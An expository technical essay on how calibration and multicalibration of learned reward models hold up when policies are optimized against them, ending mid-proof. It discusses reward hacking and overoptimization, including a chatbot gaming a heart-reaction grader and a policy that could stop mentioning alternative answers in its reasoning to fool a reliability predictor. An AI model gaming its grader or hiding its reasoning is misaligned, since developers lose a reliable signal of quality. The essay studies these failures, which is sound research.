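# Why calibration guarantees break when a learned grader is optimized against

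## Learned graders, calibrated scores and the policies trained on them

A learned grader is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score f(x, y) for the quality of the response. Language-model researchers mostly call it a reward model. Its main use is to train a second model, the policy, to produce responses that score higher. The most convenient form for the score is an estimate of the probability that a careful human reviewer would approve of the response. The reviewer's verdict is the true label, Y, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.

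Developers predict verdicts because training requires too many to collect. One reinforcement-learning run described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, so about 5.3 million responses needed verdicts. That run didn't need a learned grader because its tasks came from mathematics, coding and logic, and a program could compare the final answer with a key or run the code against test cases. Most requests have no answer key. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that automatic checks work only where someone can verify the output objectively, and that even there they do not directly capture helpfulness, safety or tone.

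For general requests, DeepSeek-AI therefore trained two graders, one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. It used preference-based rewards in only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement-learning stage. The company found that more steps may lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without writing better responses.

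Most graders learn from comparisons. A reviewer sees two responses, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x and picks the better one. Training then fits scores r so that the probability of picking y₁ over y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 5 to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so a score of this kind is not yet a probability of approval.

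Yes-or-no verdicts lead to a probability more directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes P[Love], a grader at Meta that estimates the probability that a user will attach a heart emoji to a chatbot's message. Users attach hearts to about 0.1% of messages, but the Meta team raised the share to 10% in the training data. If the training data and real usage differ in nothing else, a raw output of 0.5 corresponds to a true chance of roughly 0.9%. This distortion preserves the ranking of responses, but the scores no longer predict how many users will react.

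### Calibration

A grader f is calibrated if its scores match approval rates. For every score v that occurs, the average true label Y among outputs with that score is v, or E[Y | f(x, y) = v] = v. The table compares two invented graders on the same 1,000 responses, 500 of which reviewers approve.

| Score | Responses with that score | Approval rate, grader A | Approval rate, grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
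| 0.2 | 300 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Grader A is calibrated. Grader B is overconfident, although its average score of 0.5 is correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and approval rate, weighted by how many outputs have each score; it is 0 for A and 0.09 for B. The Brier score is the average of (Y − f)², so lower is better; it is 0.196 for A and 0.25 for B. Real scores seldom repeat exactly, so the usual practice is to sort predictions into bins and compare the average score with the approval rate in each bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) does this for reward models.

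Now take a third learned grader, which gives every response 0.5. Its ECE is 0 because reviewers approve half of the responses. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) notes that any predictor that always outputs the average label is perfectly calibrated. This grader is useless as a reward because it scores all responses the same. Its Brier score is 0.25, the same as grader B's, yet B would be much better to train on, because picking a response that B scores at 0.8 over one that it scores at 0.2 raises the chance of approval from 35% to 65%.

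Calibration is thus a weaker property than accuracy, and a low ECE is no evidence that a grader is worth optimizing. The constant grader's scores lack spread. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) formalizes this: if spreading out one calibrated predictor's probabilities around the same mean gives those of a second calibrated predictor, the second predictor's probabilities are worth at least as much to any decision-maker.

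In practice, accuracy and calibration often improve together. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 69.56% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.72% for a baseline model, compared with 90.90% accuracy and an ECE of 5.18% for the best version of its own grader. Developers can also train for both at once. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) rewards a language-model grader according to the Brier score of its output probabilities, or a logarithmic equivalent.

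Every figure in the table is an average over a particular collection of outputs. The fit distribution is the distribution of prompts and responses used to fit the calibration. The responses usually come from the reference policy, π₀, the policy before optimization. A grader can do well on policies other than the one that supplied its data. Han and colleagues compared average P[Love] scores with live reaction rates for ten versions of Meta's model and found a correlation of 0.95. But Meta had not optimized any of those versions directly for hearts, and a policy trained against the grader is a harder case.

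### Optimizing a policy against the grader

The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the model's weights, and a larger n means stronger selection.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the grader scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximizes

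E[f(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the policy in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to language models, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring, and it stops the outputs from becoming too different from those on which the grader was trained.

The penalty requires a measure of how far the policy has moved. The density ratio, w, is how many times more likely an output is under the new policy than under the fit distribution. If the prompts stay the same and the calibration data came from π₀, then w(x, y) = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). KL divergence is the average of log w over the new policy's outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

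Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt briefly 90% of the time and at length 10% of the time, and the trained policy does each half the time. The density ratio is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the short answer and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the long one. The KL divergence is 0.5 · log 0.56 + 0.5 · log 5, or about 0.51 nats. It would be zero if training had not changed the policy.

The KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the base policy is close to log n − (n − 1)/n when ties and repeated responses are rare. This formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

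The penalized objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues set out:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(f(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for f and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). The policy affects only the second term, which is largest when π equals π*. Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum.

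The ideal policy's density ratio is therefore exp(f(x, y)/β)/Z(x). The grader's score determines how much likelier each output becomes, whether or not that score is right. In the example, moving from nine-to-one against a long answer to even multiplies its odds by 9. A score advantage of 0.22 for the long answer produces that change when β = 0.1, and would multiply the odds by 81 when β = 0.05.

### Overoptimization

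It is hard to measure with people how true quality changes as the score rises, because each point on the curve needs many new labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of people. It treated the score of a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" graders of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, recording the gold and proxy scores along the way.

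The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, and Gao and colleagues named this effect overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score fits

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at zero by d = a/b, at which point the selected responses are no better than the reference policy's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it has passed at least one real prediction.

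Larger proxies and more data both helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize more, but the test covered only two policy sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL, and its effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be especially sensitive to their training settings.

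Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score falls. If the proxy were the truth plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy score, because selection would partly reward the noise. They therefore expected the decline to come mainly from outputs outside the proxy's training distribution, such as very long answers when the grader has learned to score longer answers higher. This is their interpretation, and the experiment did not isolate the cause.

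Older evidence from human labellers suggests that the curve is not peculiar to experiments where a gold model stands in for people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that when summaries were optimized against a grader, labellers at first preferred the results. As optimization grew stronger, their preferences fell behind the grader's predictions, and eventually the grader's scores ran opposite to human judgment.

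The pattern also appears with language-model judges that score responses against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one costing twenty times as much graded the same test responses. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose, though Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes. *MetaRubric* (2026) also reports a training reward that rises while scores from a panel of stronger judges fall. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate the achievable gain to the amount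 of preference data as well as to KL.

None of these curves shows whether the label itself was a good choice. Training on P[Love], a grader that predicts heart reactions, raised the rate of those reactions by up to 28% in a live test, but pushing it too far produced a chatbot that closed its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!". Such closings may well get real heart reactions. If so, the problem is the choice of label, and making the grader better at predicting that label can't fix it.

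When the labels are sound but the grader is wrong, recalibrating the grader doesn't change the result of best-of-n if it preserves the order of the responses. The same response still scores highest, so the gold score declines exactly as before. Gao and colleagues noted that best-of-n was unaffected when they recalibrated their proxies after the experiments by rescaling the scores to fit held-out labels. A finer correction can change the order. Multicalibration, for instance, requires calibration within many groups of outputs at once, so it can lower the scores of long medical answers without changing those of short ones. If this guarantee is fitted on the reference policy's outputs, would it prevent the decline once a policy trains against the corrected grader, and if not, what would?

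## Fitting the correction and stating exactly what it guarantees

An exact statement of multicalibration needs a list of groups and a tolerance, α. A group is a set of prompt-response pairs that a stated test picks out. Let g(x, y) be 1 for a pair in the group and 0 for any other pair. The residual is the true label minus the score, Y − f. A grader is α-multicalibrated if, for every listed group g and every score level v,

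|E[g(x, y) · 1{f(x, y) = v} · (Y − f(x, y))]| ≤ α.

Here 1{f(x, y) = v} is 1 when the score equals v and 0 otherwise, and the average is over the fit distribution. Outputs that share a group and a score level form a cell. The left side of the inequality is the cell's violation, which is the cell's share of all outputs times the size of its average residual. Groups may overlap. The list of groups normally includes the group of all outputs, so the requirement includes ordinary calibration.

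The grader that gives every response 0.5 is calibrated but useless, and it fails multicalibration at a small enough α if the list of groups includes one whose approval rate isn't 0.5.

*Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea as a fairness condition that requires calibrated predictions for every subpopulation a specified class of computations can identify, including overlapping ones. The formula above follows a later restatement in *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023). The original definition, in the 2017 preprint *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, limits the average residual inside each cell without multiplying it by the cell's share, and leaves a fraction α of each group unchecked. For small groups, a predictor can satisfy one version and fail the other.

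The restated formula also works only if scores repeat. If a grader gives 10,000 responses 10,000 different scores, each cell holds one response. No violation in that sample can exceed 0.0001, so even a terrible grader passes. Rounding the scores into bins first, as in ordinary calibration checks, prevents this.

### The patching algorithm

The fit starts from a trained grader, a list of groups and a sample of labelled outputs.

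1. Sort the outputs into cells, one for each combination of group and score level.
2. For each cell, compute its share p of all outputs and its average residual δ.
3. If p·|δ| is at most α in every cell, stop.
4. Otherwise, pick a cell where p·|δ| exceeds α and add δ to the score of every output in it. The new score, v + δ, is the cell's approval rate.
5. Go back to step 1, because the patch has moved outputs to a new score level and may have disturbed other groups that contain them.

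The grader's weights do not change. The finished correction is a sequence of rules that the developer applies to each new output, so the developer must be able to tell which groups that output belongs to.

The loop must end because each patch lowers the squared error by more than α². Since δ is the average of Y − v in the cell, E[(Y − v)²] = E[(Y − v − δ)²] + δ² there, and the patch removes the δ². Over all outputs the reduction is p·δ², which equals (p·|δ|)²/p. This is more than α² because p·|δ| exceeds α and p is at most 1. The squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/α² patches. That limit is 10,000 patches for α = 0.01, or 2,500 if the grader starts with a Brier score of 0.25.

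This limit does not depend on the number of groups, but the work of finding a violated cell does. Deng and colleagues count only the patches and leave the search aside. They note that it is at least as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best rule in a class when no rule need fit perfectly. Their own algorithm moves the scores by a small fixed step instead of the whole average residual, and for squared error a step of α also buys a reduction of at least α². (The constant printed in their proof is twice what the algebra gives, which leaves the 1/α² rate intact.)

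In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) round the scores to multiples of about α after every patch, so that the number of levels stays bounded and each cell keeps enough data. They measure a group's error by its average squared calibration error and prove that, with this rounding, the loop halts in fewer than 4/α² iterations.

Another variant replaces the explicit list of cells with gradient boosting, which adds small models one at a time to reduce the loss. According to *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026), whenever a group violates the requirement, adding one more small model lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the violation. The size of the next update therefore puts an upper bound on the remaining violation, and a developer can use that size to decide when to stop adding models.

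All these arguments treat the averages as known, but in practice they are estimated from a finite sample, and a loop that reuses the same labels thousands of times can start making corrections that fit noise. Deng and colleagues recommend a fresh sample for each round or, where labels are scarce, statistical techniques designed for repeated use of the same data.

### A calibrated cell that hides two kinds of answer

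The following invented example will come up again. A developer has 10,000 labelled responses from the reference policy, and 1,000 of them score 0.9. Most of those 1,000 are plain answers, but 100 make confident, unsupported claims, and reviewers reject most of the 100.

| Responses scoring 0.9 | Number | Approved | Average residual | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 900 | 882 (98%) | +0.08 | 0.09 × 0.08 = 0.0072 |
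| Confident but unsupported | 100 | 18 (18%) | −0.72 | 0.01 × 0.72 = 0.0072 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 0 | 0 |

The cell as a whole is perfectly calibrated, so if the only listed group is "all outputs", the correction changes nothing, and the grader still gives 0.9 to answers that reviewers approve 18% of the time.

Even if the developer does name the unsupported answers as a group, their violation is 0.0072, which is within a tolerance of α = 0.01. It would have been only 0.009 if reviewers had rejected all 100. When a cell's share of the outputs is below α, its violation is always within an absolute tolerance of α, however wrong its scores are. The violation is small because unsupported answers are rare in the reference policy's output, and training against the grader can make them common.

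With α = 0.005, the algorithm does patch the unsupported answers, moving their score from 0.9 to 0.18 and lowering the Brier score by 0.01 × 0.72² ≈ 0.0052. Only plain answers remain at the 0.9 level, where the group of all outputs now has a violation of 0.0072, so a second patch raises their score to 0.98 and lowers the Brier score by another 0.0006. Both patches corrected violations of 0.0072, but the patch to the smaller cell lowered the Brier score nine times as much.

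The error that remains at α = 0.01 is large enough to detect with the labels available. If 100 responses scored at 0.9 were calibrated, their approval rate would typically vary by about 3 percentage points from sample to sample. This group's rate falls short by 72 points, or 24 times as much. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) build their test in *Measuring multi-calibration* on this kind of comparison. For each group, they sort the outputs by score, add up the residuals in order and take the range of the running total. They divide that range by the noise expected under perfect calibration and report the worst group. They found that small groups produce mostly noise without that division. Dividing by the expected noise makes a small group with a large error stand out, as the unsupported answers would.

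### Correcting a judge for biases with and without names

Two applications from 2026 show how the method performs on real model outputs. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* introduces CaLLM, which corrects a language model that compares two answers and outputs its confidence that a human would prefer the first. Such judges have a known tendency that can lead them to favour an answer because of its position or length, or because a model from the judge's own family wrote it. CaLLM treats each of these biases as miscalibration within a group of comparisons, such as those where one answer is longer than the other.

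Some biases have no name yet, so CaLLM gives the correction algorithm a numerical representation of each comparison, built from text embeddings and the judge's original confidence, and lets the algorithm search it for errors. This raises a question about any bias group that the representation only partly captures. For a group g, the average residual within any band of scores I is at most the largest value over the bands of

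[α·τ_h + P(I) · (λ·φ + ψ·χ)] / P(g = 1, I).

The terms are as follows:

- α·τ_h is the tolerance, scaled by the noise to expect for h, a function of the representation that stands in for the group.
- λ is the part of the judge's error that the representation does not reveal, and φ is the part of group membership that it does not reveal.
- ψ measures how badly h approximates the visible part of membership, and χ is the systematic error still visible in the representation, plus an allowance for the tolerance.

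Because the terms multiply, a group can be protected even if the representation barely identifies it, as long as the representation captures the judge's errors. If the representation misses both the group and the errors, no amount of fitting helps. The paper gives an example of a judge that always answers 0.5 and is perfectly calibrated, but is wrong by as much as 0.5 on average within a hidden group.

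Naming a group means adding its membership to the representation. This makes φ and ψ both zero and reduces the limit to α·τ_g / P(g = 1, I), where τ_g² is the average of g·f·(1 − f). If the group contains only the unsupported answers, τ_g at a score of 0.9 is √(0.01 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.03. With α = 0.01, the average residual can be at most 0.01 × 0.03 / 0.01 = 0.03, so CaLLM's tolerance would require correcting the 0.72 error. In the same cell, the absolute tolerance allows an average residual of up to α/p = 0.01/0.01 = 1, so it doesn't limit the residual.

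The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge on five datasets of human or benchmark preferences, each with between 709 and 73,900 comparisons. One dataset lacked the information to test model-family bias, leaving 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Without naming the groups, CaLLM reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best competing methods reduced it by about 36%, 22% and 31%. Most competing methods use no human labels, so part of CaLLM's advantage may come from using them. But in all 14 cases, CaLLM also beat methods that fit a single overall correction to labelled data.

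Naming the groups reduced the error further, with the error for length falling by about 32% on average and by about 49% on the largest dataset. On ArenaExpl, a set of 53,800 comparisons by chatbot users, the position error fell from 3.7% to 2.5%. On MT-Bench, which has 709 comparisons, it fell only from 13.4% to 12.5%. Adding groups helps little without enough labels to estimate their errors.

Multicalibration also raised accuracy by an average of about 4.6 percentage points over the raw judge. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proves that accuracy must improve if the corrected judge's confidence in the decisions it changes outweighs the remaining tolerance. In the 0.9 cell, for example, moving the 100 unsupported answers from 0.9 to 0.18 changes them from predicted approvals to predicted rejections, so the grader is right about 82 of them instead of 18.

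These tests fitted the correction on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, so they measure performance on the distribution that supplied the labels. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* also warns that its guarantees weaken for rare groups. Position and length take a line of code to compute, but a developer who wants to name "confident but unsupported" needs a reliable way to detect it in every response the grader scores.

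### Finding groups in the model's reasoning

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a real cell much like the invented one. The researchers started with a predictor of whether a language model's answer is correct, multicalibrated by topic. On computer-security questions where it gave 70–80% confidence, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the predictor looked well calibrated.

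The researchers then split the cell by whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, considered several plausible answers. Accuracy was 50.0% when it did and 90.6% for the other 53 responses. Mean confidence was about 76% in both subgroups. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 50.0% figure comes from only about 34 responses, a count inferred from the published percentages, and because the researchers chose the cell as an illustration.

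Their broader results are better evidence. They wrote questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim, had a language model answer them for each response, and used each answer to define a group. They then ran the patching algorithm for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on four question-answering benchmarks. Compared with topic groups alone, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score on held-out questions by 11.3% on MMLU, 15.0% on MMLU-Pro, 12.4% on TriviaQA and 4.5% on PopQA. Reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone on three benchmarks but worse on PopQA, with a Brier score of 0.125 against 0.114.

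Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can reduce the error only if they make a more valuable patch available at some step or expose a violation that remains at the end. Even then an improvement isn't certain, because the algorithm takes the best patch available at each step, and a new group can change which patches it takes afterward.

The MIT predictor is meant for deciding how to present an answer, for example with a warning. Fedorova and colleagues never use its scores as a reward or training signal, and they say the method therefore gives the model no incentive to manipulate its reasoning. Their experiments do not test a policy trained on these scores, which would have that incentive. Such a policy could learn to stop mentioning alternative answers without becoming more accurate, and the 50.0% subgroup would then be harder to find.

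### Correcting the grader with what a reviewer can see

A correction based on computable groups can use only information from the grader's inputs or an added test. A human reviewer may notice information that is missing from those inputs, or present in a form that the chosen class of models cannot use. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a way to find this side information and build it into a prediction.

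They start from a class of models F, for instance all decision trees up to a certain depth. A set S of inputs is α-indistinguishable if every model f in F satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α.

Inside such a set, no model in the class has more than a weak linear relation to the outcome. A multicalibrated partition divides all inputs into sets of this kind. Their Algorithm 1 then works as follows:

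1. For each set in the partition, collect the training cases with their true outcomes Y and a human expert's predictions Ŷ.
2. Fit a simple model in each set that predicts Y from Ŷ alone, such as a linear regression.
3. For a new case, find the set it belongs to, ask the expert for a prediction and put that prediction through the set's fitted model.

Theorem 4.1 compares the result with every model in F. For linear regression with coefficients γ and β in set k, it states that

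E_k[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4·Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E_k[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α,

where the subscript k means that the average or covariance is taken within the set.

The proof compares two predictors with the best constant prediction, whose squared error is the variance of Y. A model f in the class can reduce that error by at most twice its covariance with Y, and so by at most 2α. Regression on the expert's prediction reduces it by Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)²/Var_k(Ŷ), which is at least four times the squared covariance because predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. If the expert's prediction has no linear relation to the outcome in some set, the regression gives it a weight of zero.

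Suppose that in the 0.9 cell no model in the class can distinguish plain answers from unsupported ones, but a reviewer can, and predicts 1 for plain answers and 0 for unsupported ones. The covariance between prediction and verdict is 0.882 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.072. The theorem guarantees that squared error falls by at least 4 × 0.072² ≈ 0.021, apart from the 2α allowance. The error actually falls by more, from 0.090 to 0.032, because the regression scores plain answers at 0.98 and unsupported ones at 0.18. Patching produced the same scores once the developer had named the group.

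A second theorem gives a test for side information when the models in F make yes-or-no predictions. If in every set some model in F accounts for everything the expert knows about the outcome, the covariance between the expert's prediction and the outcome is at most √(α/2) in each set. A larger covariance in any set shows that the expert is adding information that F lacks.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah tested the method on 500 chest X-rays with eight algorithms and three radiologists. The radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well overall at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The partition isolated 148 patients, 29.6% of the sample, for whom every algorithm predicted atelectasis. The algorithms therefore found every case in this subset but cleared none of the patients without the disease. One radiologist found 84.0% of the cases and correctly cleared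 42.9% of the patients without it.

That information is useful, but it does not make the radiologist a better replacement. The published rates correspond to 106 patients with the disease and 42 without, so the radiologist was right about 107 of the 148, while the algorithms were right about 106 by always answering yes. The radiologist's advantage appears in measures that reward distinguishing patients with the disease from those without it, which supports using the human judgment as an input to a fitted model, as Algorithm 1 does. The radiologists saw only the same images as the algorithms. They may also have had an advantage, because the true label was the majority vote of five other radiologists, who may read images in similar ways.

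A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), studied a setting where the expert does have more information, using data on 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. For most scores on a standard risk scale, doctors' decisions to admit patients predicted bad outcomes among patients with the same score. The doctors could examine the patients, while the scale uses only nine recorded inputs.

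Algorithm 1 is hard to use for training a policy because it needs a human prediction for every new case. Reviewers can't provide one for each response in a run that scores millions, although the partition may show where a limited number of reviews would add most. A training run also falls outside the setting of the theorem. Alur and colleagues set aside problems where predictions affect the outcome, and they list changing distributions among the limitations. A grader's score does not change a reviewer's verdict on a fixed response, but using that score as a reward changes which responses the policy writes.

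### The wording of each guarantee

The meaning of α varies across this work. The table shows four definitions applied to the unsupported answers at 0.9, before any patch, again assuming the group has no other members.

| Definition | What must not exceed α | Value | Passes at α = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Cell's share × size of average residual | 0.0072 | Yes |
| Fedorova and colleagues | Group's share × average squared calibration error | 0.0052 | Yes |
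| *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* | Cell's share × size of average residual ÷ τ_g | 0.24 | No |
| Hebert-Johnson and colleagues | Size of average residual in the cell | 0.72 | No |

A reader learns little from a claim that a grader is "0.01-multicalibrated" without the definition of multicalibration used, the list of groups and the size of the smallest group that matters.

The absolute definition guarantees that, over outputs drawn from the fit distribution, the average residual in each cell (one listed group at one score level) times the cell's share is at most α. This bounds only averages, so the grader may be wrong about any single response. The tolerance also applies to each cell separately, so a group spread over ten score levels can reach α at every level, and if the residuals all have the same sign, they add up to 10α for the group.

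For a group that is not on the list, CaLLM's limit includes the extra terms for what the representation misses, and computing them requires knowing the group and having labels for it. The theorem on human side information guarantees that, within each set of a partition, the fitted predictor's squared error is at most 2α higher than that of any model in the chosen class. That error can still be large if the class is weak and the expert knows little.

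These averages are all taken over the distribution that supplied the labels. To apply the guarantee to a trained policy, a developer must also show that averages over the trained policy's outputs follow from averages over the reference policy's outputs.

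## Working out which changes in the policy the guarantee covers

Averages over a new policy's outputs follow from averages over the reference policy's outputs if reviewers would still give each output the same verdict. Let m(x, y) be the chance that a reviewer approves response y to prompt x. Training changes how often the policy writes y but leaves m(x, y) alone, so the density ratio w converts one average into the other:

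E_new[Y − f] = Σ P_new · (m − f) = Σ P_fit · w · (m − f) = E[w · (Y − f)].

The sums run over all prompt-response pairs, and E without a subscript is an average over the fit distribution. The middle step replaces P_new with w · P_fit, so the reference policy must have some chance of writing every response that the new policy writes. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern et al., 2022) gives the same identity for the outcome Y, as the basis of a standard method in survey statistics. The version above applies it to the residual.

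The invented cell at score 0.9 shows how much depends on the weights. Its average residual is +0.08 for plain answers and −0.72 for unsupported ones. Suppose 0.9 is the highest score and the grader is exactly right about every output it scores lower. Two new policies each raise the share of outputs at 0.9 from 10% to 65%.

| | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers at 0.9 | 9% | 58.5% | 45% |
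| Unsupported answers at 0.9 | 1% | 6.5% | 20% |
| Lower scores | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| Approval rate at 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Average residual, all outputs | 0 | 0 | −0.108 |

Policy A makes both kinds of answer 6.5 times as common, so the grader's errors on them still cancel. Policy B makes plain answers 5 times as common and unsupported ones 20 times as common, so the errors sum to 0.09 × 5 × 0.08 − 0.01 × 20 × 0.72 = −0.108. If the two policies have the same mix of lower-scoring outputs, the grader gives them the same average score, but the reviewers' approval rate is 10.8 percentage points lower for policy B.

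### Policies that change the mix of cells

Suppose that w is a weighted sum of cells, so that w = Σ c_j · 1{cell j}. Substituting this into the identity gives

E_new[Y − f] = Σ c_j · E[1{cell j} · (Y − f)].

Under the absolute definition of multicalibration, each average on the right is at most α in size, so the new policy's average residual is at most α · Σ|c_j|. This bound holds when w lies in the span of the cells, which is the set of all such weighted sums.

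A strong argument for calibrating on the reference policy's outputs is that the developer can fit one correction without knowing what the new policy will be. The correction covers every policy that only changes how common the listed cells are, such as one that writes more long medical answers when those are a listed cell. For any such policy, the grader's average score predicts the approval rate to within the bound, and reviewers don't have to label anything new.

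If the developer lists unsupported answers as a group, policy B's density ratio is in the span. It is 5 on the whole 0.9 cell, with another 15 on the unsupported answers, and 0.39 on each lower level. With nine lower levels, the weights sum to 23.5, so the bound for α = 0.01 is 0.235. The actual error is 15 × 0.0072 = 0.108, all from the one violation permitted under the tolerance.

The bound is weak when a policy makes a rare cell much more common. Raising a cell's share from p to q takes a weight of q/p, which adds α · q/p to the bound. For a policy that writes only the unsupported answers, this term is 1, so the bound doesn't limit the error. Ye and Li (2026) give a more general form of this bound in *Multicalibration Boosting*. If h is any non-negative function in the calibrated class, and the new distribution is the old one reweighted in proportion to h, the error is below α/E[h].

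They also analyse a stopping rule that treats rare cells better. It divides the violation for each function h by √E[h²], which for a cell of share p is √p. Ye and Li prove that, with enough labels, the finished grader very probably satisfies

|E[h · (Y − f)]| ≤ (2α/κ) · √E[h²]

for every h in the span of the corrections available to the algorithm. The constant κ, between 0 and 1, measures how close the search comes to finding the worst violation. Setting h = w turns this into a bound on the new policy's error. For policy B, √E[w²] is about 2.5, so with α = 0.01 and κ = 1 the error is at most 0.05. For the policy that writes only unsupported answers it is at most 0.2, where the absolute definition gave 1. The algorithm has to work harder for this: the unsupported answers' violation is 0.0072/√0.01 = 0.072 on the new scale, so the rule would not let it stop before correcting them.

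Both bounds limit only the average over all of the new policy's outputs. Keeping the grader calibrated inside a particular cell requires more, because the relevant weight is then w times the cell's indicator. In practice, the developer must also list the intersections of groups. Ye and Li prove a version of this for classes that contain the products of density ratios and group functions.

### Universal adaptability

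Kim and colleagues developed the idea for surveys in which a statistician has labelled records from a source population and wants the average outcome in a target population with a different composition. The usual method is to estimate each record's propensity score, the probability that a record with those characteristics comes from the source, and use it to reweight the labelled records. This requires a new estimate for every new target. Kim and colleagues instead fit one predictor on the source and average its predictions over unlabelled records from any target.

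They call a predictor universally adaptable if its error on every target is at most a fixed amount larger than the error of propensity reweighting. Their theorem uses a class of propensity models, each of which implies a density ratio. If the predictor's average residual is at most α when weighted by each of these ratios, the fixed amount is α plus the average gap between the modelled and true ratios. When the class contains the true ratio, the gap is zero, reweighting is unbiased, and the predictor's error is at most α. The theorem needs only multiaccuracy, a weaker property that limits the average residual in each weighted group without splitting the group by score.

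Kim and colleagues tested the method on 15-year mortality in two US health surveys. The death rate was 27.7% among the 20,050 adults in the source survey and 17.6% in the target survey, so using the source rate to estimate the target rate gives an error of 10.1 percentage points. Propensity reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points. A random forest trained on the source survey had an error of 1.1 points, which multicalibration reduced to 0.5. Most of the improvement over the source average therefore came from using a prediction model. Multicalibration reduced the error in 11 of 12 demographic subgroups but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 points among people aged 75 and over.

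Kim and colleagues' second test is closer to policy optimization because it made the shift steadily more extreme. They estimated the ratio between an online opt-in survey and a set of higher-quality surveys, then raised it to higher and higher powers. Halving β has the same effect on the ideal KL-penalized policy, since it squares exp(f/β). A predictor corrected with linear regressions kept its error low throughout. One corrected with decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift but badly when a logistic model had. So how well a correction transfers depends on whether its groups resemble the shift, which is a reason to build the groups from policies.

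In Ye and Li's simulations, enlarging the class with more groups and finer score levels improved calibration but could slightly raise the squared error, particularly when it split the data into many small cells.

### Policies that select by score

Some policies need no groups of responses at all, only a grader that is calibrated within each prompt. This means that among the reference policy's responses to prompt x that score v, reviewers approve a share v. Now let the new policy reweight the responses to each prompt by score alone, so that w(x, y) = u(x, f(x, y)) for some function u. The grader remains calibrated within each prompt. The proof, derived here and not quoted, takes three lines:

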